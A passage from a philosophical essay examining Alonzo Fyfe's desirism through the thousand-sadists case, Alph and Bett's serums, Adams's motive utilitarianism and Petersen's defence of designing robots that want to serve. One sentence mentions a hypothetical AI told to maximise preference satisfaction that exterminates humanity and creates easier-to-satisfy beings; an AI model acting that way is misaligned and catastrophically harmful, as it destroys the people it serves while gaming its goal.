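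But if fulfilment has no value in itself, neither does having few thwarted desires. People have reason to turn the knob down only if doing so would serve one of their desires. The child and the child's parents have such a reason. The sadists may have one too, if they fear each other or have children of their own. But a sadist who cares only about seeing this child tortured has no reason to turn the knob down, and he may have a reason to turn it up if he needs help. So the knob shows that everyone could avoid the conflict if nobody were a sadist, but not that everyone has a reason to want this.

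We could also imagine a second knob for the child's aversion to torture, and turning it to zero might end the conflict as well. DanielLC, a contributor to a utilitarian forum, asked why we should weaken the sadists' desire rather than the child's aversion. In *Preference Satisfaction versus Desire Fulfilment*, faithlessgod (2008), an online defender of desirism, answered that the sadist's desire creates the conflict and the child's aversion only responds to it. This seems true, but it isn't clear why it should matter to a theory based only on how desires affect each other.

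He had two better answers. Praise and blame can usually change a desire to hurt people, but usually not an aversion to pain. And a child who felt no pain would still want to do many things that torture would prevent. We could add that an aversion to pain helps people avoid injuries, so weakening it would thwart many of their other desires, whereas people can do without sadism.

### From the knob to a single choice

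Fyfe denies that we can use the knob to determine what a person should do on a particular occasion. In his example, a father reads to his child at bedtime. People have reason to promote parental love, but the father reads because he loves his child, not to promote anything. If everyone had to spend all their time promoting good desires, parents could never act on the love that others had encouraged in them. Fyfe therefore asks first what it is good for people to want, then uses the answer to work out what they should do.

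This can lead Fyfe to approve of an act that fulfils fewer desires than an alternative. *Kmeson's Question* (2008) illustrates this with five choices, in each of which option A would fulfil more and stronger desires than option B. People can acquire one of two desires. The first leads them to choose A every time except in the fourth choice, and the second leads them to choose B every time except in the fourth. The second desire gives a better result only in the fourth choice, so people have reason to promote the first. Fyfe concludes that B is the right act in the fourth choice.

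One might ask why people shouldn't acquire a desire that leads to A all five times. Fyfe replies that only someone whose single desire was to fulfil desires would always choose the most fulfilling option. Since no human being can be like that, he thinks nobody ought to be. But there are many possibilities between having his first desire and having no interest except fulfilling desires. In a post on lying from the same week, Fyfe himself describes aversions with built-in exceptions. A good person, he says, would lie to Nazi soldiers to protect a Jewish family and feel no guilt. People could learn a similar exception for the fourth choice if they could recognise it. The example is therefore convincing only for choices that people can't reliably recognise, or that are too rare to be worth teaching them about.

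Kmeson, the reader who prompted the post, imagined two people with ten equally strong desires each, five of them fulfilled. A third person can fulfil two more of the first person's desires by leaving one of the second person's fulfilled desires unfulfilled, and can do this repeatedly. Two of these exchanges would leave the first person with nine fulfilled desires and the second with three, raising the total from ten to twelve. Kmeson asked what a desire utilitarian could say against these exchanges.

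Fyfe replied that the first person's desires are bad because they can be fulfilled only by thwarting the second person's, and that rewarding them would encourage others to acquire them. Kmeson noticed that by this test the second person's desires were twice as bad, since fulfilling each one would thwart two of the first person's. Kmeson then made the case harder by supposing that the third person could not influence anyone's desires, only decide how much fulfilment each of the other two got.

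Promoting better desires is impossible in such an exotic choice, but Fyfe answered that the third person would still act on desires acquired in the real world. In the real world, the more people have of something, the less they usually gain from more of it. Someone given one $100 bill after another will spend the first on what he wants most and may eventually have so many that he burns one for fun. People therefore have reason to teach one another to dislike outcomes in which one person gets everything. Fyfe concluded that the third person should give both people a fairly equal share, even though this might not fulfil the most desires in Kmeson's example.

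He reasons the same way about a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient to save five. We have reason to want our neighbours to be averse to killing, because people who would kill whenever they expected it to do more good than harm would often be mistaken. Someone with this aversion will refuse to kill the patient even in a story where killing is certain to save more lives.

This is a sensible account of how a real person should act in a strange situation. Fyfe also uses it to explain why our reactions to imaginary worlds are unreliable. We can ask what desires the inhabitants of such a world would have reason to promote, but whether we like the answer depends on desires we acquired in our own world. The explanation is plausible, since anyone brought up to hate cruelty will be appalled by torture even in a story where it does no harm overall.

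But if our reactions to invented cases are not evidence against desirism, they can't be evidence for it either. Fyfe discusses the thousand sadists to show that his theory avoids a conclusion that everyone finds absurd. He could reply that real crowds have enjoyed cruelty, so this case is much closer than Kmeson's to the conditions that shaped our reactions. He could then keep the support he gets from the thousand sadists, but he would also have to take seriously any other realistic case in which his theory gives an answer we find absurd.

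### Three ways to read "tends to fulfil other desires"

Whether desirism avoids the absurd conclusion depends on what it means for a desire to tend to fulfil other desires. faithlessgod pointed out that a theory that adds up everyone's preferences will give different recommendations whenever the mix of people changes, and he thought desirism avoided this problem. DanielLC doubted it, because a sadist who tortured the child would help fulfil the desires of 999 other people.

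Suppose a smaller population, a village of ten people. Each has five ordinary desires that being tortured would thwart, such as wanting to sleep and to walk without pain. Some villagers, including Dora, are sadists, who also want somebody else in the village to be tortured. All these desires are equally strong. Only Dora can torture anyone, and the only person she can overpower is a young boy who isn't a sadist. If Dora has the sadistic desire, she will torture the boy, and the effect on other people's desires depends on how many of her neighbours are sadists.

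| Sadists in the village, including Dora | Other people's desires fulfilled | Other people's desires thwarted | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | +3 |

We might read "tends to fulfil" as referring to the sum over the actual population. In a village with nine sadists, Dora's desire would then be good, and it would be right for her to torture the boy. Her desire would become good as soon as the village had seven sadists. Fyfe wants to avoid this result, but some of his explanations suggest this reading. In a post from January 2008, he argues that we must take all desires into account, just as we must include every number when we add up a column and every resident when we work out the centre of the American population. By that argument, we can't leave out the desires of the other eight sadists.

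Fyfe can't exclude the sadists for having bad desires, since whether those desires are bad is the question. He might reply that the sadists all share one desire, and that a desire doesn't count in its own favour. DanielLC anticipated this by imagining a group with different motives. One person wants to torture the child, another wants to test the torture chamber, and a third is a kind man who wants the sadists to be happy. Torturing the child would fulfil all of these desires.

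On another reading, we ask what would happen if everyone had the desire. Fyfe described moral reasoning this way in September 2012, when he wrote on Atheist Ethicist that people defend moral claims by asking what effects they could expect "if everybody had the same sentiment". Shaun, a reader, suggested in a comment on *A Desire to Thwart the Desires of a Minority* (2016) that Fyfe should say this explicitly, because many people take "tends to fulfil more desires than it thwarts" to mean simply that it does fulfil more.

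Suppose all ten villagers wanted somebody else to be tortured, and each of them eventually became a victim. Torture would thwart fifty ordinary desires and fulfil only ten, even if we count the villagers' desires for torture. If nobody wanted anyone tortured, torture would thwart no desires. Dora's desire is therefore bad, however many sadists the village has today.

DanielLC could not see why it should matter to Dora what would happen if other people had her desire. The best answer is that condemning Dora affects everyone who hears it, so it makes sense to ask which desires the villagers have reason to promote in everyone. Still, condemnation never reaches everybody, and its effects fall somewhere between changing one person and changing the whole village.

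The result also depends on how we describe the desire. A new participant in the forum discussion argued that every sadist would want a society that protected him from the others. But faithlessgod warned that sadists might well protect one another and torture, without qualms, people they all regarded as acceptable victims. Suppose the desire that spreads is for this particular boy to be tortured. Even if he somehow came to share it, torturing him would thwart five ordinary desires and fulfil ten desires for his torture.

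We could avoid this by excluding desires about particular people or groups, but then we would also have to exclude a father's love for his own child, which Fyfe considers good. We could instead count only ordinary desires, so that nothing would offset the five desires that torture would thwart. But desires for torture are reasons for action for the people who have them, and in the 2008 post Fyfe says that excluding anyone's desires makes a prescription less than universal.

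In a comment under *What Is Desirism?*, faithlessgod suggests a third reading, on which we ignore how desires are distributed and look for relations between desires that hold in any population. In the table, the number of thwarted desires is always five, but the number of fulfilled desires depends on how many sadists there are. Torture always thwarts its victim's desires, and it pleases other people only if they are sadists. For this reason, faithlessgod prefers to discuss two people on an island, where neither can be in a majority. One wants to torture the other, and if he lacked that desire, nobody's desires would be thwarted.

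This is the most convincing answer to the thousand sadists, but desirism would then support far fewer judgments about other matters. An aversion to taking people's property serves their desires only if they care about keeping what they have. In a population that didn't care, the aversion would help no one and might hinder people. So the aversion isn't good in every population, yet Fyfe needs it to be good in order to say Ben was wrong to take Ana's bicycle. We could restrict the test to populations similar to ours, but then we would need to know which similarities matter.

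Much of what Fyfe writes combines the first two readings, so that people's actual desires determine what they have reason to encourage everybody to want. In the village with nine sadists, this depends on who might be tortured. If anyone might be the next victim, each sadist has one desire that favours sadism and five that count against it, so they all have reason to condemn it. If only the boy will ever be tortured, the sadists' nine desires favour sadism and only his five oppose it.

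### The missing method of weighing

The village is easy to analyse because its desires are all equally strong. Real desires vary in strength, and one reader complained that Fyfe never gives a calculus for weighing them. The same reader thought examples such as rape and child abuse make the omission easy to overlook, because everyone already agrees about the answer.

DanielLC gave an example in which people don't already agree. Two people share a house with you, and one wants to paint it red while the other wants to paint it blue. DanielLC asked whether it is good, bad or neutral for you to want a blue house, and what happens if six billion people want it to be blue and only one wants it to be red. If we add up desires over the actual population, wanting blue is clearly good in the second case. If we ask what would happen if everyone had the desire, the two preferences are about equally good,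 since people who all wanted red would be as content as people who all wanted blue. Neither preference is good in every population.

When pressed on this, faithlessgod replied that people's ends can be incommensurate, meaning no common measure applies to them, and that no single desire is best for everyone to have. This may be true, but it leaves open whether the preferences of six billion people should affect what colour you want.

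He could say that the colour of a house isn't a moral matter. He couldn't say that about DanielLC's other example, which replaces the child with a rich man, the torture with taxes that cost the man more than he gets back, and the sadists' pleasure with benefits for everyone else. Most people think the benefits can justify the taxes, so they must think that the desires of many can sometimes outweigh the desires of one. A desirist can point out that people have reason to promote the desire for a hospital but not the desire for the rich man to suffer. But the desirist would still have to decide how much tax the hospital was worth.

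Fyfe is more optimistic than faithlessgod about measurement. He thinks we can assign a number to how well a state of affairs fulfils desires, though he admits that this may not be simple. He points out that scientists studied temperature for over a century before they could answer comparable questions about it. The comparison is fair up to a point, because people could tell that boiling water was hotter than ice before they had a reliable scale. Similarly, we can be confident that people have more reason to discourage lying than to encourage it, even if we don't know how much more. But early thermometers responded to something people had already identified, whereas in the house example people can't agree on an answer even when they know how many desires there are on each side.

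Another forum discussion, *Desire Utilitarianism* (2008), opened by RyanCarey, was about whether a desirist who did have a method of weighing would simply be a utilitarian. One participant, Arepo, argued that if changing people's desires is the most effective way to fulfil desires, anyone who wants to maximise fulfilment will recommend it too. The British philosopher R. M. Hare, whom faithlessgod quotes, gives this some support. Hare thought that a wise educator who wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible would discourage sadistic desires, because satisfying them gets in the way of satisfying preferences as a whole. Such an educator would turn down Fyfe's knob for utilitarian reasons.

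In answer to Arepo, faithlessgod proposed that we should prefer to increase the fulfilment of desires by means that do not decrease it. If this means that nobody's desires may be thwarted, it forbids the torture without any weighing, since torture always thwarts the victim's desires. But it would also forbid the taxes, and it gives no guidance about the house, because either colour would disappoint somebody. If it means only that total fulfilment must not fall, we need to know how to calculate it.

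Desirism does not need a method of weighing reasons when nearly everyone's reasons support the same conclusion, as they do on lying and theft. But when a majority enjoys a cruelty it is safe from, its reasons conflict with the minority's.

### A majority that wants a minority thwarted

Shaun's argument against desirism, which Fyfe answers in *A Desire to Thwart the Desires of a Minority*, is about a case like this:

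1. Most people want to see the desires of a certain minority thwarted.
2. The desire to thwart the minority therefore fulfils more desires than it thwarts.
3. So it is a good desire.
4. The right act is the one that a person with good desires would perform.
5. So the right act is to thwart the minority.

Fyfe begins by asking whether the "people" in the first step are human beings. If they are, their desire could change, and we can ask what reasons they have to keep it. Members of the minority and their friends have reason to condemn it. Everyone else lives with the danger of war, murder, theft and fraud, so they have reason to promote a general aversion to thwarting others, and therefore to condemn the majority's desire too.

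An objector might insist that we must accept the first step. Fyfe replies that we would then be accepting both a fact about what most people want and a moral premise that their desire is legitimate and nobody may criticise it. He says that this premise is hidden in the argument and assumes that desirism is false.

This reply doesn't work as it stands. "Most people in this town want the minority thwarted" describes what people want. We can suppose that it is true and still condemn them, just as we can suppose that a man committed a murder without supposing that he was entitled to. Shaun also tries to show that the majority's desire is good by Fyfe's own definition of a good desire, rather than assuming that it is beyond criticism.

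Fyfe does have a good objection to the second step. Even if we know how many people want the minority thwarted, we don't know what other effects this desire has. It might break up friendships or make people more willing to be cruel to one another. Shaun conceded that if a good desire is one that would fulfil more desires if everyone had it, his second step is false and the argument fails.

An objector can repair the argument by supposing that the majority are always kind and helpful to each other, so their cruelty towards the minority never spreads. This supposition only describes what people want and do, and includes no moral premise. Fyfe answers that such people would no longer be human. They would be more like an alien race, and we would need a science fiction writer to fill in the details before we could say what they should do.

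But people who are kind to their own group and cruel to outsiders are not very alien. As faithlessgod observed of the sadists, social groups often protect their members and deny that protection to others. Slaveholders could be generous neighbours. It may be unrealistic, though, to suppose that nobody in the majority ever loves anyone in the minority, or that habits of cruelty never carry over into how the majority treat each other. Fyfe can reasonably say that real majorities nearly always have some reason to condemn their own cruelty, but he can't conclude that this reason outweighs what they gain from it without the method of weighing that his critics have asked for.

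Although Fyfe won't judge what the aliens should do, he thinks human beings could condemn them. We have reason to promote kindness and an aversion to cruelty, and these attitudes would lead us to side with the alien minority and perhaps to help them. He thinks this holds even if the alien majority has no reason to condemn its own behaviour.

So human desires provide the reasons for this condemnation. Some of these reasons are instrumental, because a person who is comfortable with cruelty on another planet may be dangerous to people on this one. The instrumental reasons would disappear if we could be indifferent to alien suffering without becoming less kind to each other. People who already care about suffering wherever it happens would still have a direct reason to help the victims. The victims also have reasons to condemn the majority, whatever humans want.

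It remains unclear whether the aliens act wrongly or only in a way that we have reason to condemn. In 2008 Fyfe argued that a universal prescription must take all desires into account. If human and alien desires count together, the desires of enough cruel aliens could outweigh ours and their victims'. If each population has its own standard, the same treatment of a minority could be wrong among human beings and right among aliens. Fyfe's statement that condemning the cruel majority is "the right act among humans" suggests the second view, which resembles Harman's relativism.

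### Newton's point masses

Fyfe's caution about aliens is surprising, because he explains his theory with imaginary worlds that are much stranger. He starts with Alph the stone-gatherer and adds other people and desires one at a time. He has said he worried that critics would call such a story irrelevant to real life. A lecture on Isaac Newton by the philosopher Daniel N. Robinson reassured him. In Robinson's account, Newton ignored the details of the planets and worked out how an ideal mass, concentrated at a single point, would move around a centre of force. Physics teachers similarly use frictionless surfaces and massless strings. Fyfe believes he can demonstrate every element of morality by gradually making his simple world more complex.

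The two attitudes are arguably consistent. We know everything relevant about Alph, because Fyfe has told us that he has one desire and what it is. But we know only one thing that the alien majority wants and very little about the rest of their lives, which is too little to draw conclusions about them. The two examples also have different purposes. Alph's world illustrates what it is to have a reason, and we can understand it without having any feelings about stones. Critics describe the cruel majority to make us horrified by what desirism implies, and Fyfe thinks this horror comes from desires that suit our own world.

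A critic can reply to Fyfe by supplying the missing details. In the village with nine sadists, we know how many desires there are, how strong they are, and what would fulfil or thwart them. We can stipulate that only the boy will ever be a victim and that the villagers' cruelty will never spread. That leaves no details for a science fiction writer to add. If Fyfe can say what is good and bad for any population with malleable desires, as he claims, he should be able to do so for this village. Its unfamiliarity is no reason to refuse, just as a physicist would not refuse to calculate the path of an imaginary planet because it was unlike any she had seen.

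The comparison with Newton is also weaker than Fyfe suggests. Newton proved that a uniform sphere attracts objects outside it exactly as if all its mass were at its centre, so he knew that treating a roughly spherical planet as a point would make little difference. Fyfe has no similar proof that what his simple worlds omit makes little difference. Alph's world can help to explain what a reason is, but it has only one person with one desire, so it can't help us decide between conflicting reasons. In particular, it can't show how to weigh one person's desires against another's, which is the problem that critics raise about the sadists and the minority.

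Fyfe could make his position consistent by giving a conditional answer to the question about the village. If the villagers are exactly as described, and reasons come from actual desires, then the nine have reason to keep their sadism and the boy has reason to want it gone. Fyfe could accept this and say that our horror at it is no evidence against his theory. Whether the sadism was a good desire would still depend on how he weighed nine desires against five and whether he counted only the villagers.

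## Which desires to give a newly created agent

The villagers in the last example already had their desires, and the difficulty was weighing them. Someone who makes a new agent has to choose which desires to give it. Fyfe works through a simple case in the *Desirism Book*, where he adds a second person to the universe of Alph the stone-gatherer.

### Alph's two syringes

Alph, whose only desire is to gather stones, has a limited number of them, so he spends half his time scattering the ones he has gathered. Fyfe then introduces Bett, who has no desires, and gives Alph two syringes. The red serum would give Bett a desire to gather stones, and the blue serum a desire to scatter them.

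Suppose the day has ten working hours and both men gather and scatter at the same speed. Each hour of gathering then requires someone to spend an hour scattering.

| What Bett wants | Alph gathers | Alph scatters | Bett does what he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 hours | 5 hours | – |
| To gather | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| To scatter | 10 hours | 0 hours | 10 hours |

The second row assumes that the two gatherers share the scattering equally. Fyfe expects each to wait for the other to do it, in which case they would gather less. Even if they do share it equally, a second gatherer is no use to Alph, while a scatterer doubles the time Alph spends doing what he wants, so Alph has a reason to give Bett the blue serum.

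Alph has this reason even though he doesn't care about Bett, fairness or cooperation for its own sake. The serum doesn't make Bett care about Alph either, yet they end up with an arrangement that suits them both. Fyfe concludes that morality can exist without empathy or altruism, and that people who find such feelings in human beings are wrong to think they have found its foundation. The example can't establish this by itself because, as Fyfe says, it doesn't contain a moral system yet. He thinks the injection is closer to medicine than to morality, and that Bett deserves no blame for his lack of interest in stones.

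Without a serum, Alph would have trouble getting Bett to want anything. He could offer Bett chocolate in return for scattering, or threaten to hurt him, but Bett doesn't want chocolate and doesn't mind pain. He could also persuade Bett that scattering is good, but Bett has no desire to do what is good, so the belief wouldn't make him scatter. Fyfe compares this to believing that there is a dragon outside, which keeps people indoors only if they want to avoid being eaten.

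Alph's desire therefore determines which serum Alph has a reason to use, but it gives Bett no reason to accept or refuse the injection. A maker who loved scattering would have a reason to choose the red serum instead, and would be no more mistaken than Alph.

After the injection, Bett has a reason to scatter stones and a reason to want Alph to go on gathering them. He would also have a reason to refuse an antidote, since he would probably stop scattering if he no longer wanted to do it. But if Alph had used the red serum, Bett would have had the same sort of reason to keep his desire to gather. Bett would want to keep the desire that either serum gave him, so Alph can't choose between the serums by asking what Bett would later want to keep.

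Alph does best by making someone unlike himself. One reader of *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, a LessWrong post about what future creatures should want, gave the opposite advice, which was to create creatures with exactly your own values unless a compromise would serve those values better. The right choice depends on whether the maker wants to do something himself or wants it done by anyone. Alph wants "I am gathering stones" to be true, and a second gatherer would want the same thing about himself, so they would compete. If Alph wanted stones to be gathered no matter who did it, a copy of him would be an ally. Each would gather for five hours, for a total of ten, which is as much as Alph could get with a scatterer.

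### From the serum to praise

Fyfe later replaces the syringe with praise. Bett begins as an automaton that follows Alph's instructions, and when Alph praises him for scattering stones, he acquires a desire to scatter them for its own sake. The praise changes his brain, as the serum did. Fyfe stresses that Bett isn't working to earn praise, since he has no desire for it. Fyfe adds that even then, scattering stones is hardly an obligation.

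Something more like morality appears when Fyfe gives both men an aversion to their own pain. Each now has a reason to condemn the other for causing pain, because condemnation will give the other an aversion to causing it. Fyfe imagines a community of a hundred Alphs and a hundred Betts who do this, and expects that we would translate what they say as "It is wrong to cause pain to others." He calls this a proto-moral system. It has the same gap we saw with Ben and his neighbours, because Alph's aversion to his own pain gives him a reason to change Bett but not to change himself.

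Fyfe also stipulates that praise and condemnation are imprecise. They can create an aversion to scattering stones fairly easily, but an aversion to scattering red stones takes more work, and an aversion to scattering a red stone after a blue one takes even more. People who shape one another's desires this way tend to end up with general desires. This helps explain why, in Fyfe's community, condemning someone who hurts you also protects your neighbours.

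A maker with a precise serum would not need to give an agent general desires. Alph could give Bett an aversion to hurting Alph and leave him indifferent to everyone else's pain. If a hundred Alphs each had such a serum, they could make a hundred Betts, each averse to hurting his own maker but no one else. The Alphs might still have reason to agree on a broader aversion, but they could no longer count on producing one just by protecting themselves.

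Fyfe remarks that Alph treats Bett only as a means but doesn't sacrifice Bett's interests, because he gives Bett ends that complement his own. That is true of the blue serum, but it might not be true if Alph had other serums. Suppose an ordinary scatterer would rest for two hours a day, so Alph would have to scatter for one hour himself and could gather for only nine. Suppose also that a third serum would make Bett scatter for all ten hours but leave him in constant pain, which he would hate. Alph could then gather for ten hours, so his only desire would give him a reason to use the third serum, and nothing he wants would count against it.

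### Ranking motives by their effects on everyone

One way to rule out the third serum is to judge Bett's motives by their effects on everyone, including Bett. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Robert Adams (1976) examines a theory of this kind, which holds that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it does more for human happiness. A morally perfect person would have the most useful desires a human being could have, in the most useful strengths. If Alph and Bett enjoy doing what they want, the blue serum is better than the red one on this theory, as Alph thinks. But the theory would rule out the third serum, because one more hour of gathering would hardly make up for a life of pain.

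Adams argues that the most useful desire is not a desire to maximise utility. His example is Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack had planned to spend only the morning there, but he stays all day because he wants to see as close to everything as he can. He will miss his dinner, spend several hours driving at night, which he hates, and have trouble finding a place to sleep. He is now looking at carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't much enjoy and won't remember well. He knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped them, but he goes on looking.

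Act utilitarianism judges each act by its effects on happiness, so it implies that Jack acts wrongly by staying at the screen. He would have left if he had cared more about utility than about seeing everything, but Adams thinks he would then have enjoyed the whole cathedral much less. So Jack's enthusiasm may have produced more happiness than a motive that would have made him leave on time, even though it led him to do several things that act utilitarianism condemns.

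Someone might object that Jack should have kept his enthusiasm and cared even more about utility. Adams replies that a strong concern to get as much utility as possible tends to get in the way of enjoying life. He also denies that the benefits of the enthusiasm justify the time at the screen, since the enthusiasm causes both Jack's staying there and his enjoyment of the rest of the cathedral, but the staying doesn't cause the enjoyment. So a maker who wanted a new agent to produce as much happiness as possible shouldn't assume that making it want exactly that is the best way.

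On Fyfe's theory, Jack's act need not be wrong, because whether an act is wrong depends on the desires behind it. Adams has some sympathy with this result. He describes a view he calls conscience utilitarianism, on which we have a duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience we could have would demand it. Such a conscience would probably not trouble Jack about the choir screen, though it would object to shoplifting even when the harm was slight.

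Fyfe asks which desires people have reason to promote, but Adams asks which motives it is good to have. To show the difference, Adams describes Martha, who is dominated by the desire to maximise utility. She realises that she and her friends would be happier if she became absorbed in particular things. She tries to do so but never manages it. Mary has always had such interests. Martha has acted as well as she could, but a motive utilitarian still has some reason to say that she has lived less well than Mary. A desire can be good to have but not worth promoting if it is too hard to teach. With a serum, the two questions have nearly the same answer, because Alph can give Bett one desire as easily as another.

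Adams also sees a problem with judging a type of motive by what would happen if everybody always had it. He wants some way to judge types of motive, because a general's bloodthirstiness may occasionally do more good than a kinder motive and still be a worse motive. But this test ignores the advantages of people wanting different things. Fyfe's stones illustrate the problem. If both men want to gather stones, each can do so for five hours. If both want to scatter them, the result is the same, since somebody has to gather the stones before they can be scattered. Only when one man wants to gather and the other wants to scatter can each do what he wants for ten hours. The test misses this benefit, and so does the reading of desirism that relies on it.

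Adams considers judging a motive by its probable effects, averaged over anyone who might have it on any occasion. This allows for diversity, but the result depends on how we describe the motive. A desire to protect Henry Franklin may also be a desire to protect one's husband, the head of the government, and a man who has betrayed the public's trust. Desires of these kinds would have very different average effects. Adams doubts that any purely utilitarian theory of motives is correct, though he thinks usefulness is a great advantage in a motive.

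Even if motive utilitarianism were correct, it would not give Alph a desire-based reason to spare Bett, because Alph doesn't want people to be happy. Motive utilitarianism takes Bett's pain into account because it treats happiness as valuable whether or not the maker cares about it.

### Servants who want to serve

Real makers might care about more than stones and still want an agent that is useful to them. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen 2007) defends making robots that are people in the morally important sense and are designed to want to do jobs humans find unpleasant. A laundry robot might find the smell of clean clothes as rewarding as humans find sex. Petersen denies that it would be a slave, because slaves have to work against their will. He thinks it would clearly be wrong to give an existing person servile desires against their will, but his robots have their desires from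 the beginning. Bett falls between these cases, because he exists before the injection but has no will for Alph to override.

Petersen compares his robots to retrievers, which breeders have selected to enjoy fetching. Nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing a stick for it, and he doesn't think this would change if the dog became as intelligent as we are and still loved to fetch. Fetching would seem unfulfilling to us, but we don't have the dog's desire to do it.

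Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, develops the defence with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. He goes through the buttons in order:

1. The first button makes an ordinary human being from a couple's genetic information. The method is unusual, but the result is a child like any other.
2. The next makes a person with a similar mind out of metal and plastic. Petersen thinks the material makes no moral difference.
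3. Another makes a person who takes unusual pleasure in sculpture or mathematics. Parents already try to produce such tastes by education.
4. Another makes a person who likes nothing better than making other people happy.
5. The last makes a person who loves doing laundry, or looking after one family's children.

If pressing the earlier buttons is permissible, Petersen finds it hard to say what is wrong with pressing the last one. To show that design doesn't make a desire less free, he imagines that natural selection eventually produces humans with a much stronger love of art and science. It would be strange to call these humans less free than we are, and equally strange to call an exact duplicate made by the machine less free.

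This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a desire designed by somebody else can't really be an agent's own. But natural selection has no purposes to criticise, so the reply doesn't show that a designer's purposes are irrelevant. We may criticise parents who have a child only to get an unpaid nurse for their old age, even if the child turns out to love nursing.

The philosopher Mark Walker objects to the last button. In a passage that Petersen quotes, he imagines the Mary Poppins 3000, a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after your children. It hurries from the assembly line to your house and begs for the chance. Walker calls it a "happy slave" because its makers have robbed it of its autonomy, the ability to choose and carry out its own plan of life. The nanny doesn't want a different plan, so his objection rests on the value of autonomy rather than on the nanny's desires. He thinks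 the makers should respect autonomy even if the nanny doesn't miss it.

Petersen replies that a nanny with a strong desire to look after Jack and Jill is as free as a sculptor with an equally strong desire to sculpt. He also considers Kant's principle that we must never use a person merely as a means. We use the nanny as a means, but we also let it pursue its own ends, just as a shopkeeper and a customer serve each other's purposes. A person must also be able to reflect on desires and reject them, as Gandhi did when he refused food. Petersen says that if a laundry robot came to reject laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery.

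His defence therefore requires makers who will respect the servant's desires once it has them. Alph would not, because if Bett lost interest in scattering, Alph would have a reason to inject him again and no reason to refrain.

Another problem with the nanny does rest on its own desires. Jack and Jill will grow up, and the nanny's highest goal may then go unfulfilled for the rest of its life. Petersen accepts that we would owe our servants something if their goals could no longer be fulfilled. If people stopped wearing clothes, he says, we should provide the laundry robots with some unnecessarily dirty ones. But nobody can turn Jack and Jill back into children. Makers who cared about the nanny would do better to give it a desire to look after children in general.

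Another objection is that a life of laundry is a poor one, however much the robot enjoys it. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because some pleasures are higher than others. For Mill, the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. Petersen points out that a laundry robot might know Shakespeare's plays well and still prefer laundry. If we go by what the majority prefers, makers could turn laundry into the higher pleasure by producing enough laundry robots. To avoid this, the objector has to say that Shakespeare is better whatever anyone prefers, which appeals to a value that doesn't depend on desire.

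Petersen also discusses the worry that willing servants would change the rest of us. People who get used to them might start to expect the same service from people who don't want to give it. Desirism can adopt this objection most easily, because it concerns how a practice shapes other people's desires. Petersen answers that we already understand that some people like haggis and others don't, and he suggests introducing such servants cautiously, with a strong education programme. That may be enough, but he has no evidence about how living with willing servants would affect anyone.

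Many people who accept willing robots would still be horrified by willing human servants, such as the workers in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who are bred and raised to embrace menial jobs. Petersen argues that whatever makes it wrong to create such people will not apply to robots. A follower of Aristotle might say that engineering takes human beings away from their natural way of living well, while robots have no natural function except the one their makers give them. But a desire-based theory can't draw this distinction, because it must treat a human being and a robot alike if they have the same desires and the same effects on other people.

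Petersen rules out making people who want to kill, who will predictably be miserable, or who crave tasks that are dangerous for them. He also mentions an animal in one of Douglas Adams's comic novels that wants to be eaten and can tell the diners so. Petersen thinks creating it is probably impermissible "on various grounds", but he doesn't say what they are. If the animal wanted nothing except to be eaten, the meal would fulfil its only desire. An objector could point to the diners' disgust, or to the danger that they would become callous. But someone who thinks the makers wrong the animal itself has to hold that its life matters more than the animal thinks it does. The same applies to a servant that would gladly die to save its owner a few minutes' work.

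Petersen admits he sometimes feels there is something wrong with the buttons he defends. He also warns that we should leave a wide margin for error, because people who would gain from cheap labour have a strong incentive to believe it is permissible.

### Whether fulfilling a created desire is a benefit

Petersen argues that making the laundry robot can't harm it, because before it had its desires there was no robot to harm. If the makers had pressed the button for a sculptor instead, they would have made a different person. His claim is more cautious than the thought that they do the robot a favour if it always has plenty of laundry. He also allows that making the launderer may be worse than making the sculptor, since an act can be wrong for producing less well-being overall, even if it is worse for nobody in particular.

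But makers who can push both buttons can create both lives, so they only have to decide whether to add the launderer's. Petersen thinks this is permissible if the launderer's life is worth living. If its lower pleasures made it wrong to create, he says, we should also try to prevent the birth of animals, whose pleasures are lower still.

The reasoning assumes that a fulfilled desire can count in favour of creating the agent that has it. Peter Singer considered a view that denies this, which he called the moral ledger model, in which desires are like debts. It is good to pay a debt you already have, but there is nothing good about borrowing money just to pay it back. On this model, giving the robot a desire for clean clothes creates a debt, and washing the clothes pays it off. The makers have gained nothing overall, and if the clothes stay dirty, they have made things worse.

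The model avoids an awkward result by not counting each fulfilled desire as a gain. If it did, Alph could improve the world by making Bett want the stones to be hard, a desire that would be fulfilled without anyone doing anything because they already are. *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* describes a more frightening version, in which people program an AI to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and it exterminates humanity and creates beings that are easier to satisfy.

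Most people die with some desires unfulfilled, however, so the model implies that it would have been better, as far as their own desires are concerned, if they had never existed. Singer rejected the model because it would make voluntary human extinction a good outcome. He had also defended the view that we must consider existing people's preferences but have no duty to create new people whose lives would be worth living. If this means that creating someone is neither better nor worse than not creating them, then a wonderful life and a barely decent one are each equal to no life, and so should be equal to each other. But anyone who had to create one of them would choose the wonderful life.

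*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* tries to avoid these problems by judging creatures by the kind of values they have as well as by how well their lives go. On this view, a population of human beings with 50 units of welfare is better than a population of happy animals with 100. This leads to a puzzle. Suppose a group of happy animals has a total welfare of 100 and a group of suffering animals has −75. The combined total is positive, so creating them all seems acceptable. Replacing the happy animals with human beings who have 50 units should be an improvement, but the total would then be −25, which is bad according to the post. An update to the post traces the puzzle to a confusion between never creating certain beings and killing them once they exist. Even if we may create a person whose life would contain 100 units instead of one whose life would contain 95, we may not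 kill the person with 95 units, once they exist, to make room for the other.

Fyfe denies that fulfilling a desire has any value in itself, so creating a new desire is neither good nor bad in itself. Scattering stones matters to Bett once he wants to do it, and to anyone else whose desires it serves. Fyfe's view therefore doesn't require us to produce easily satisfied creatures or to regret that anyone was born. But it leaves a new agent with no protection from makers who don't care about it.

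### Whether the new agent's future desires count

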